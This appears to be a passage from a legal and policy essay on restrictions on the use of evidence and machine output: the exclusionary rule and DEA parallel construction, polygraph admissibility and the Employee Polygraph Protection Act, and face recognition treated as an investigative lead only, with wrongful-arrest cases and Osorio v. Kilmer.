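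Much of the federal caseload was fraud and embezzlement, where searches seldom matter. The National Institute of Justice's *The Effects of the Exclusionary Rule* (1982) therefore examined California felonies, and it reported a "major impact". California prosecutors rejected 86,033 felony cases from 1976 to 1979, 4,130 of them (4.8 per cent) because of search problems. Nearly three-quarters of these 4,130 were drug cases, and four were murders. Of the defendants released because of search problems in 1976 and 1977, police rearrested about 46 per cent within two years, which the report used to indicate the harm to society. But it did not compare them with defendants released for other reasons, so the figure cannot show that they were unusually dangerous.

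Davies (1983), in *A Hard Look at What We Know (and Still Need to Learn)*, objected to the choice of denominator. Police had referred 520,993 felony cases to prosecutors in those years, and 4,130 is only 0.8 per cent of that. Davies put the rejection rate for drug arrests at 2.4 per cent. The Institute had highlighted a rate of about 30 per cent, but that came from two Los Angeles offices. A brief to the Supreme Court from former members of a federal crime task force wrongly claimed that prosecutors had rejected 71.5 per cent of California drug cases over searches. That figure was the share of search-related rejections that involved drugs.

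Davies estimated that the exclusionary rule led to the loss of at most 2.35 per cent of felony arrests in total. In a footnote to *Leon*, the US Supreme Court broke this down by stage: up to 1.4 per cent when police and prosecutors screened cases, 0.9 per cent at the preliminary hearing or after trial, and 0.05 per cent on appeal. For drug arrests it gave a range of 2.8 to 7.1 per cent. The Court added that a small percentage can still mean a large number of released felons. In California, for example, 2.35 per cent would be about 3,000 people a year.

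All these numbers measure cases lost because of the rule. They can't show whether it deters illegal searches, because few cases would be lost if police obeyed the law, but also if they lied successfully about their searches. The Institute acknowledged that it had not studied deterrence. Testing it would require counts of illegal searches in places with and without the rule. The Office of Justice Programs, a Justice Department agency, notes in a summary of the research that keeping the rule in some jurisdictions and changing it in others might provide such a test.

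### The case against the rule

Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, complained in 1926 that "the criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered". Oaks added that the rule does nothing for an innocent person whose home the police ransack, since there is no evidence to exclude. It also gives the individual officer little to fear, because the loss falls on the prosecutor. Oaks could not find one police department that disciplined officers when a judge excluded their evidence. The rule cannot deter an officer who only wants to take a gun off the street or harass a gambler, since no trial will follow.

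Oaks wanted to abolish the rule, "but not quite yet", and replace it with a practical right to sue officers or their employers. His model was Toronto, where illegally seized evidence was admissible and juries readily awarded damages against the police. Since 1982, however, Canada's constitution has required judges to exclude evidence if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute.

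The Supreme Court considered the argument for civil suits in *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006). Detroit officers with a valid warrant had announced themselves but waited only a few seconds before entering. By five votes to four, the Court refused to exclude the drugs and gun they found, partly because victims could sue and police forces had become more professional. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that nobody had cited a reported case in which a plaintiff won more than token damages for this kind of violation alone. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in 2014 that officers in 44 large jurisdictions had personally paid only 0.02 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases. Cities paid nearly all the rest, which gives them some reason to train their police, but exclusion gives prosecutors a similar reason to press for better training.

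Defenders of the rule point to changes in police practice after *Mapp* in 1961. *Exclusionary Rule*, an encyclopedia article, reports that in states new to the rule, warrants in major cities rose from a handful to hundreds a year and police departments began teaching search law. In *Is The Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?*, Canon warned against drawing quick conclusions from one city. His data on 19 cities showed marked changes after *Mapp* in some and none in others, and a 1973 survey indicated growing compliance.

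Critics also complain both that the rule fails to change police behaviour and that it raises crime, which are hard to reconcile. Rubin, an economist, estimates that *Mapp* raised crime in the states it affected, mainly in smaller cities. If that is right, losing about 2 per cent of arrests is unlikely to explain much of the increase, so the police must have changed their behaviour. Oaks saw the problem in 1970 and told the police to stop claiming that the rule handcuffed them. Someone who goes free because the police could not lawfully have searched him would also have gone free if they had obeyed the law, so his release results from the Fourth Amendment itself.

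I think the evidence supports a modest claim.

The exclusionary rule probably improved training and the use of warrants in departments that wanted convictions, but did little to restrain officers who did not expect a trial.

### Parallel construction

The exclusionary rule depends on the defence being able to find out how an investigation began. In August 2013 Shiffman and Cooke, two Reuters reporters, revealed that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had been hiding the origins of some investigations. The agency's Special Operations Division passed tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and phone records to other investigators. It ordered them to leave the division out of reports, affidavits and testimony, and to rebuild the case from ordinary police work, which a training document called "parallel construction".

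A former agent described how it worked. The division would tell agents to look for a certain vehicle at a certain truck stop. The agents would ask the state police to "find an excuse to stop that vehicle", and a drug dog would search it. Afterwards everyone would act as if the case had begun with the traffic stop.

Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer who sees a real traffic violation may stop the car whatever the true motive, so the stop itself may be legal. If the original tip was also lawful, no Fourth Amendment violation has occurred, although the defence has still lost the chance to test the tip. If the tip came from an illegal search, the drugs are derived evidence with no independent source, since the tip is the reason anyone stopped the car. A judge who knew this should exclude them, and the deliberate concealment would make a good-faith argument very difficult. But the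 defence has to produce some evidence of an illegal search before the government must explain where its information came from, and the only reason for the stop given in the file is a broken tail light.

DEA officials said the technique was legal, had been used almost daily since the 1990s, and was meant to protect sources, not withhold evidence, according to *IRS manual detailed DEA's use of hidden intel evidence*, a second Reuters report copied to the Infowarrior mailing list. Secrecy can be a legitimate aim, but federal law has let judges review classified material in private since 1980, so protecting a source does not require misleading the court.

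Human Rights Watch later tried to find out how common the practice was. JURIST's *HRW* (2018) reports that the group used interviews, court records and government documents to identify 95 suspected cases between April 2016 and October 2017. The Intercept (2018) quotes the group's conclusion that agencies may be doing this "frequently and possibly even daily". The 95 cases can't establish a rate, because the researchers could only look where something had already seemed odd. Human Rights Watch's *What does parallel construction look like?* (2018) compares detecting the practice to spotting something hidden under a newly laid floor. The group had the most evidence about the DEA, but it found that other agencies had also admitted asking local police for such stops, which officers call "wall stops".

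In Becker's formula, parallel construction lowers p, the chance of detection. A defence lawyer has every reason to look for an illegal search, but examines only the search recorded in the file. The same method would work for any forbidden source, including prohibited software, that points to something an investigator can find again by permitted means. Finding a permitted route to a known answer is much easier than finding the answer in the first place.

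Federal law contains a partial remedy. When a defendant in federal court claims that evidence came from unlawful surveillance, the government must confirm or deny it, but a defendant who doesn't suspect surveillance won't make the claim. A stronger rule would require investigators to tell the judge how every case began, in private if necessary. That rule would still depend on agents reporting honestly, unless the agency that supplied the tip also had to keep a record that a judge could compare with their reports.

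## Lie detectors: legal to own, restricted in courts and workplaces

American courts exclude lie-detector results mainly because they doubt their accuracy, whereas the Fourth Amendment rule excludes evidence even when nobody doubts its accuracy. The polygraph, the best-known lie detector, is the closest precedent for restricting AI output, because an examiner uses measurements of a person to infer something nobody can observe. Congress has never banned the polygraph, and anyone may buy one, but courts and private employers face tight limits on how they may use the results.

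### How the test yields a verdict

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin. The examiner infers whether a person is lying by comparing their reactions to different questions, because none of these measurements is a measure of lying.

Criminal investigators mostly use the control-question test. If $500 is missing from a safe, the examiner asks "Did you take the $500?" and also a control question that would make almost anyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever stolen anything from an employer?" In theory, the thief worries more about the first question and an innocent person worries more about the control question. The examiner scores both reactions, counting a stronger reaction to the $500 question as a sign of deception and a stronger reaction to the control question as a sign of truthfulness.

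The theory works only if the person believes the machine can detect lies. In an interview before the test, the examiner tries to convince the person that it catches every lie, often by asking for a harmless lie and then "detecting" it. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists, notes that some of these demonstrations involve tricking the person. Even so, an innocent person who is terrified of a false accusation may react most strongly to questions about the accusation, and fail.

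### Frye, the states and Scheffer

In 1922 James Frye went on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., after confessing and then retracting his confession. William Moulton Marston, a psychologist, had tested him with an early lie detector based on blood pressure and was ready to testify that Frye was telling the truth. The judge refused to allow the testimony, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. It held that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted Marston's test.

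*Frye* set a standard for admissibility, so a better machine could in principle pass it. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, some jurisdictions still use the standard. Most have replaced it with Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which judges apply through the *Daubert* reliability test.

Most states exclude polygraph results completely. Others admit them if both sides agreed to this before the test, and New Mexico admits them more generally. Requiring prior agreement prevents defendants from taking a test in private and disclosing the result only if they pass, though it doesn't make the polygraph more accurate.

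The Supreme Court considered a complete ban on polygraph evidence in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman, had become an informant for Air Force investigators in 1992. He gave a urine sample and took a polygraph test before the urine results came back. The Air Force examiner found "no deception" when he denied having used drugs since enlisting, but the urine contained methamphetamine. Scheffer wanted to use the polygraph result at his court-martial to support his claim that he had not knowingly taken the drug. He was barred from doing so by Military Rule of Evidence 707, which the president had adopted in 1991. This rule is unrelated to the draft federal rule of the same number. It bars the result, the examiner's opinion and any mention that somebody took or refused a test.

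The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the ban did not violate Scheffer's right to present a defence. Justice Thomas's opinion relied on the lack of any consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable. Four of the eight justices in the majority doubted that a complete ban was wise, and noted that the government's heavy use of polygraphs was inconsistent with its argument that they were unreliable. Justice Stevens emphasised the same inconsistency in his dissent.

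The military rule excludes lie detector results however good the test was. This saves courts from arguing about each examiner's methods, but it will also exclude results from any accurate lie detector invented later, until a president changes the rule.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even when a test is right most of the time, most of the people it flags can be honest. The National Research Council gave the example of an imaginary workforce of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person nine times out of ten. Research suggests that polygraph screening would be less accurate than that.

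The examiners must choose how suspicious a chart has to look before somebody fails. The Council worked out what would happen at a sensitive threshold and at a cautious one:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Cautious | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. At the cautious threshold, nearly all innocent people pass, but so do eight of the spies, and about 19 in 20 of those who fail are still innocent.

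The last column follows from Bayes' rule. In words, the chance that a person who fails is a spy equals the proportion of all employees who are spies and fail, divided by the proportion of all employees who fail. In symbols:

P(spy | fail) = P(fail | spy) × P(spy) / [P(fail | spy) × P(spy) + P(fail | innocent) × P(innocent)]

At the sensitive threshold, 80 per cent of spies and about 16 per cent of innocent people fail, and one employee in 1,000 is a spy. That gives

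(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005

The result depends mostly on the base rate, which is the proportion of spies among the people tested. Suppose instead that money has disappeared from an office and that exactly one of the five employees with access to it took it. The base rate is now one in five. With the same error rates, the chance that a person who fails is the thief is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.8), or about 56 per cent. That would justify asking more questions, but hardly a dismissal. The same arithmetic makes false positives a problem for software that claims to detect AI-written text.

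Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive. The Council found no such second test for spies. It concluded that if agencies screened with polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

### What the 1988 Act forbids

Before 1988, employers gave most American polygraph tests, and used them mainly for screening. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, in *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), estimated that 70 per cent of tests were for job applicants and 15 per cent were random checks on existing staff. The other 15 per cent were part of investigations into particular incidents, the only use for which the committee found some evidence that the test worked.

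Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which President Reagan signed in June 1988, most private employers may not "require, request, suggest, or cause" anyone to take a lie-detector test (U.S. Code, *Prohibitions on lie detector use*, 2023). They also may not use or ask about test results, or punish anyone for failing or refusing a test. The ban on requests matters because an applicant who wants the job can't easily refuse. The ban on using results covers tests that someone else gave, such as a previous employer.

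The Act covers voice stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) lists the exemptions:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees, and the federal government may test contractors' employees who do intelligence or counterintelligence work.
- Armoured car, alarm and security guard companies may test some applicants.
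- Companies licensed to make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them, and some current employees during an investigation.
- Any employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a test if that person had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects them.

Under these exemptions, private employers may use only a polygraph, not other lie detectors. Each test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may give no more than five a day. The time minimum rules out the 15-minute "quickie" examinations that Senator Orrin Hatch described in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*. The employee can refuse the test or stop it at any time, and the examiner may not ask about religion, politics, race, sex or trade unions.

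In theft investigations, the Act also prohibits employers from relying on the polygraph alone, and they cannot dismiss somebody over a failed test without additional supporting evidence. But the evidence of access and suspicion that justified the test can serve as the additional evidence, so an employer who has followed the rules up to that point may not need to find anything new.

The maximum fine was $10,000 when the Act passed. It had risen to $26,262 per violation by 2025, according to The Salus Group's *DOL Increases Civil Penalty Amounts for 2025* (2025). The U.S. Department of Labor left its maximum penalties unchanged for 2026. Workers and applicants can also sue within three years for reinstatement, promotion or lost wages. An employer can't avoid liability by having an applicant sign away these rights.

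### Before and after

American employers gave perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 lie detector tests in 1965. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests* reported an estimate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that examiners gave 2 million in 1987, 90 per cent of them (about 1.8 million) for private employers. In *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, Cross (1989) expected the Act to eliminate 85 per cent of all tests, which matches the combined share of applicant screening and random checks.

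The U.S. Department of Labor's 2023 *Supporting Statement for Information Collections* estimates that private employers give 164,000 tests a year under the exemptions. On these figures, lawful private testing is about 91 per cent below the 1987 total. The department made this rough estimate to calculate the cost of paperwork, assuming that 82,000 employers give two tests each, and it leaves out illegal tests. Still, testing would be far below the 1987 total unless the estimate were several times too low.

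The department estimates that there are 85,000 tests a year in loss investigations. Fifteen per cent of the 2 million tests in 1987 would be 300,000, so even the kind of testing that Congress allowed seems to have fallen by more than two-thirds. Some employers probably decided that the test didn't justify the notices, the long examinations and the risk of a lawsuit.

The department's enforcement record is much harder to assess. Its table of yearly totals, *All Acts*, shows 16,924 completed cases and $58.7 million in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, but combines the polygraph Act with the minimum wage, child labour and other laws. A separate public dataset covers every case since 2005. In one case, the U.S. Department of Labor announced that an administrative judge had ordered an Arizona medical clinic to pay $15,000 for asking five employees to take lie detector tests after repeated cash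 shortages. Investigators found that the clinic had not identified a reasonable suspicion against each of them. The penalty was $3,000 per person asked, a small amount for a company, although a lawsuit could cost it more.

### What the restrictions left alone

Governments continued to screen staff and recruits with polygraphs after barring shops and banks from doing so. In 1999 the Department of Energy began requiring tests for about 1,300 employees in sensitive positions, and a year later Congress extended the requirement to several thousand more. The National Research Council reported in 2003 that most American police departments also tested recruits. It judged polygraphs too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in security screening. The CIA and the National Security Agency still use them, even though Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

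Agencies argue that polygraph tests deter bad applicants and prompt admissions. The National Research Council thought this plausible, but attributed any such effect to people's belief that the machine works. It also warned that agencies that believe this too might relax their other precautions.

Police use the machine in much the same way. One examiner quoted by the Senate committee called it "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod". A detective tells a suspect that the machine has caught a lie and asks for an explanation. In most states jurors will not hear the test result, but they can hear what the suspect says next. In *Wyrick v. Fields* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld the use of statements a soldier made under questioning right after a polygraph test, because he had already waived his right to a lawyer. Military Rule 707 also admits statements made during a test, and under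 the 1988 Act an employer may use an employee's admissions as supporting evidence.

Giving a polygraph test is legal, so a confession that follows one is not the product of an illegal act. Police can therefore use a test result that no court would accept to get a confession, and its accuracy hardly matters to them as long as the suspect believes it. In 1990, Jeffrey Deskovic, a 16-year-old in Peekskill, New York, confessed to murder after an examiner told him he had failed. He spent 16 years in prison before DNA identified the real killer. At trial, a defendant who wants to explain such a false confession may have to tell the jury about the failed test.

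### Why the workplace ban held

A polygraph test is very hard to give secretly. The examiner attaches sensors to the person's body and asks questions for an hour or more, so a worker knows what happened and can complain or sue. Examiners must also keep their charts for three years and record how many tests they give each day, so inspectors have records to check.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the test was just as visible before 1988. By then twelve states and the District of Columbia had barred most private employers from requiring or requesting a test, and ten more states had barred employers from requiring one. The Senate committee found that employers often evaded these laws and that violators often went unpunished. One man told the committee that he had applied for a sales job in Maryland, where an employer could not require a test. When he declined to take one, the company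 said it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where it could require one. He then took the test in Maryland, with an examiner from Virginia.

The federal Act closed that gap by applying the same minimum rule in every state, and it required employers to display a notice of workers' rights. The notice helped because the committee had found that many victims did not know their rights. Employers also had little to lose by obeying, since the committee saw no evidence that businesses lost more to dishonest employees in states that banned the test. Employers that still wanted to assess honesty could buy written questionnaires, which the Act does not cover and which publishers sold as a replacement. In Becker's terms, violations were likely to be detected and brought employers little gain, so even modest fines could deter them.

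Software that scores honesty from a recorded interview needs no sensors or examiner, and applicants may never learn that they were scored. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a claim by a man who had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS. He alleged that software had analysed his video interview to rate traits such as conscientiousness, and that this was a lie-detector test under state law. The state's definition is broader than the federal one and includes written tests. The judge did not decide whether the software was a lie detector.

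## Face recognition in police work: a lead but not grounds for arrest

Under the usual American rule, police may run a face search on a still from a security camera and use it to find a suspect, but they may not treat the result as proof. The rule for polygraphs in criminal cases is similar. Unlike people who take a polygraph test, though, people whose faces come up in a search may never find out.

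### What a search returns

An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. The software turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for a collection of stored photographs, such as mugshots or driving licence pictures. It returns a ranked list of similar faces, often with a score for each. Clearview AI's software searches billions of images copied from the internet. The score measures how alike two pictures are, so a score of 93 doesn't mean a 93 per cent chance that they show the same person. Somebody then picks one of the candidates, or none. In a murder investigation in Cleveland, according to the Ohio branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), police testified that the search produced "multiple photos of multiple people", and investigators focused on one of them, a Mr Tolbert.

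Unless the operator sets a minimum score, the software lists the closest faces even if the culprit isn't in the collection. Even with a minimum score, it can flag innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software wrongly accepts one face in a million and searches ten million, so it flags about ten innocent people. If it also finds the culprit, a person picked at random from the eleven has a one in eleven chance of being guilty. A larger collection is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains more lookalikes.

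Tests by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show that the best programs nearly always find the right person when both photographs are good mugshots. Pictures from security cameras are often dark or blurred, or show the face at an angle. NIST also found in 2019 that many programs produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) against the city.

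### The lead-only rule

Most police policies respond to this by calling a match an investigative lead. In the terms used for other output-use rules, this is a reliance prohibition, because an officer may not act on the match alone. Under a typical template, which the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers to local police, the face recognition process "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant.

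The model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, the state's justice department, also limits police to programs that NIST has evaluated. They must keep records of every search, partly because prosecutors have to give defendants evidence that favours them. The policy requires a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups but leaves the percentage blank for each department to fill in.

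Detroit police had a warning of this kind when they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. The report on the face recognition match stated in capital letters that it was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause to arrest. The search had ranked an expired licence photograph of Williams ninth among the possible matches. Detectives put the picture in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only a video of the theft. The contractor picked Williams, who then spent about 30 hours in custody.

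Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and a set of new rules:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a line-up on the strength of a search alone, and first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- Officers must have training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
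- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. That makes it much stronger than an ordinary department policy, which a police chief can change and a suspect usually can't enforce in court.

Several states have written the lead-only rule into law. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), a law review survey, separates the states' probable-cause requirements from limits on the crimes for which police may search. Alabama forbids police to use a match as the sole basis for an arrest. Washington State has a similar rule on probable cause and requires agencies to tell defendants about the search before trial. Maryland allows searches only for listed crimes and requires additional evidence that police obtained independently, and prosecutors there must disclose the search to the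 defence. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

Virginia goes further and bars police from relying on a match at all in a warrant application, though a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence. The ban could backfire if the detective mentions only the witness who later picked the suspect out of a line-up. The judge wouldn't know that software chose the suspect first, and may give the witness too much weight.

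Federal immigration officers may be working under the opposite rule. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officials at Immigration and Customs Enforcement had told the committee's Democrats that a match on the agency's phone app was a "definitive" finding of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it (quoted in Laperruque, 2026, *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*).

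### Arrests without corroboration

The best evidence on whether police follow the lead-only rule comes from a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025. It found 23 departments with detailed records of their face recognition use. Fifteen of these, in 12 states, had arrested people the software identified, despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. One officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in a police report.

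The Post's figure shows that uncorroborated arrests happened in most of the departments whose records could be checked. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of all American departments make such arrests, because those that keep and release detailed records may be more careful than others, or may use the technology more. It also doesn't give the share of arrests that went wrong, since some of the people arrested were presumably guilty.

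The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests at the time. Basic checks, such as confirming an alibi or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of those people before they were arrested. By June 2026 the ACLU's tally had reached at least fifteen, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026).

The fifteenth was Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but that face recognition software had matched his photograph to the suspect. His lawyers allege in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the officer who applied for the warrant knew of strong evidence in Dillon's favour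 and left it out. A search of licence-plate records had indicated that his vehicles weren't in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, which was unlikely for someone living in Fort Myers. Dillon also had distinctive features that the suspect lacked, and the probe image was poor. Prosecutors dropped the case. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that he is suing several agencies, and none of his allegations has yet gone to trial.

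The judge who signed Dillon's warrant was supposed to check the evidence, but could assess only what the officer wrote down. When officers arrest somebody on the spot, no judge checks the evidence until afterwards. In September 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, used face recognition on Jason Killinger, a truck driver, and the system matched him to a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed a police officer genuine identification, but the officer arrested him anyway. Fingerprints later proved who he was. According to Killinger's amended complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration, that there was none, and that the arrest should never have happened. Because the casino ran the search, a rule covering only searches run by police would not have applied.

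Killinger was in custody for hours, but Laperruque counts at least three cases reported over the past year in which a mistaken match put somebody in jail for months. One of those jailed was Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. 102.5 The Bone's *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she was held for six months over thefts in North Dakota and is suing for $10 million. Another was Kimberlee Williams, who has demanded an apology from police departments in Maryland. In the third case, police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested a father from North Carolina. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated a Jacksonville arrest and concluded that the justice system had failed an innocent man at nearly every step. These people were in jail for so long partly because someone arrested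 in one state on another state's warrant can wait in jail before anybody examines the evidence.

### Why a line-up may add nothing

Detectives who want to corroborate a face recognition match often show a witness a photo line-up, usually of the suspect and five other people. A positive identification is not fully independent evidence, even though the witness has a separate memory. The software has searched millions of photographs for the face most like the culprit's, and if it has found an innocent lookalike, the witness is likely to choose that person for the same reason. The other five faces only need to fit a general description, so the lookalike stands out.

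Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, before the line-up, the suspect has a one in five chance of being guilty, and that witnesses pick the real culprit 60 per cent of the time. They pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, an identification raises the chance of guilt to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 75%

Now suppose the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom witnesses pick 40 per cent of the time. The chance of guilt rises only to

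(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27%

The witness may be just as confident in both cases, and the detective's report will look the same.

Detectives were investigating an attack on a security guard at a railway station near St Louis when a face recognition search with a blurry image returned several mugshots, including Christopher Gatlin's. The guard had a brain injury and remembered little of the attack. Body-camera footage showed an officer steering the guard towards Gatlin's picture. Gatlin spent more than sixteen months in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024.

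The search can also depend on which agency detectives ask. After a gunman robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, in 2019, an investigator at a state police centre found no match and offered to try again with a better image. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective took new stills and identified Francisco Arteaga's mugshot as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked Arteaga from photographs. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the defence was entitled to details of the software and the search, but Arteaga later accepted a plea deal, so no jury considered those details.

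A witness identification made after a face search can protect the officer in court. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. The victim had picked out an old mugshot of her from a line-up police assembled after a face search. In a brief supporting her lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) ended the case in the detective's favour before trial. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, but found that Woodruff had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause.

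Detroit's settlement covers line-ups as well as matches. If a rule only requires some evidence beyond the match, a detective can get it in ten minutes by showing a witness the person the software picked. Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as phone location, a fingerprint or stolen goods, would be better corroboration, and it can also clear the suspect.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

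In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered an arrest allegedly based on a face recognition match without corroboration. After someone tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank, Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, used face recognition to identify the person as Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank at the time. He then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

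According to ID Tech's summary of the ruling, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio's lawyers argued that the Florence department's own policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads and did not let officers identify anyone by it alone. They alleged that Kilmer had failed to verify the identification properly. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the suit.

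Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on 6 November. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. This makes the lead-only rule a requirement of the Fourth Amendment, at least in his court. That matters because breaking a department policy does not in itself violate the Constitution, and many people harmed by a breach cannot sue over it. On his reasoning, an officer in a town with no policy would also need corroboration before making an arrest.

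An officer who arrests someone with a warrant is usually in a stronger position than one without, because a judge has approved the arrest. Meredith found that the warrant did not settle the matter, since there was "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued it if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. Leaving out the source of an identification can therefore expose a detective to liability. Virginia's ban on using matches in applications fits awkwardly with this, because a detective there would have to mention the match without relying on it.

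Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated an already clearly established right, and argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. An officer could plausibly say that the law was unclear because few courts had ruled on arrests by face recognition. Meredith rejected the defence at this stage. If other judges agree, officers won't be able to claim immunity because the technology is new, since the requirement of probable cause is old.

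Meredith's ruling does not establish that Kilmer relied on the software alone, because at this early stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer may still produce evidence of other steps he took, and a jury could believe him. He can also appeal the denial of immunity before trial to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Until a higher court rules, other judges may disagree with Meredith, even in the same district.

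The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. In Woodruff's case, a witness had picked the suspect, and Levy ruled at a later stage, after both sides had presented evidence. A careless detective could conclude from the two cases that holding a line-up is the safe course, even though a line-up built around a face recognition match may add almost nothing. Damages also affect individual officers less than they seem to, because cities pay nearly all of them.

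### User error

Police and the companies that sell the software generally blame the people who misuse it. James White, who followed Craig as Detroit's police chief, blamed Woodruff's arrest on poor investigative work. On this view, the software worked as intended by suggesting candidates, and the detective should have checked the suggestion. Detectives also arrest the wrong person after anonymous tips and bad eyewitness accounts, and nobody proposes to ban tips. A department that trained and disciplined its officers properly could keep using a tool that has helped to solve murders.

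The ACLU accepts that the officers made mistakes but denies that warnings will prevent them. Nathan Freed Wessler, one of its lawyers, pointed out in 2024 that police had received explicit warnings in most of the wrongful arrests then known. In Williams's case, the warning was on the same document as the match. This is a strong argument against policies that consist only of a warning, and experiments on how people review a machine's suggestions partly support it. It is weaker against Detroit's new rules, which forbid a particular step, because a court can later check whether police took it. The known cases also can't show how many officers read the warning, checked the match and left the wrong person alone, because no lawsuit follows when they do.

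Some cities have instead banned their police from using the technology, beginning with San Francisco in 2019. A ban should be easier to enforce, since nobody has to judge whether the corroboration was good enough. But the Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring departments to run searches for them. Like the state polygraph laws before 1988, the bans applied only locally and did not keep out results obtained elsewhere.

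### Searches that nobody hears about

A defendant can't challenge a face recognition search without knowing about it, and police often don't disclose it. In October 2024 the Post reported on police records from 15 states covering more than 1,000 investigations. Officers had seldom told defendants about the searches, and some wrote in their reports that they had identified the suspect by "investigative means" or through a witness. Laperruque describes a Chicago police training presentation with the instruction, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." In the Cleveland case, police hid the search from the judge who issued the warrant. The trial judge suppressed the evidence from Tolbert's home, and prosecutors appealed.

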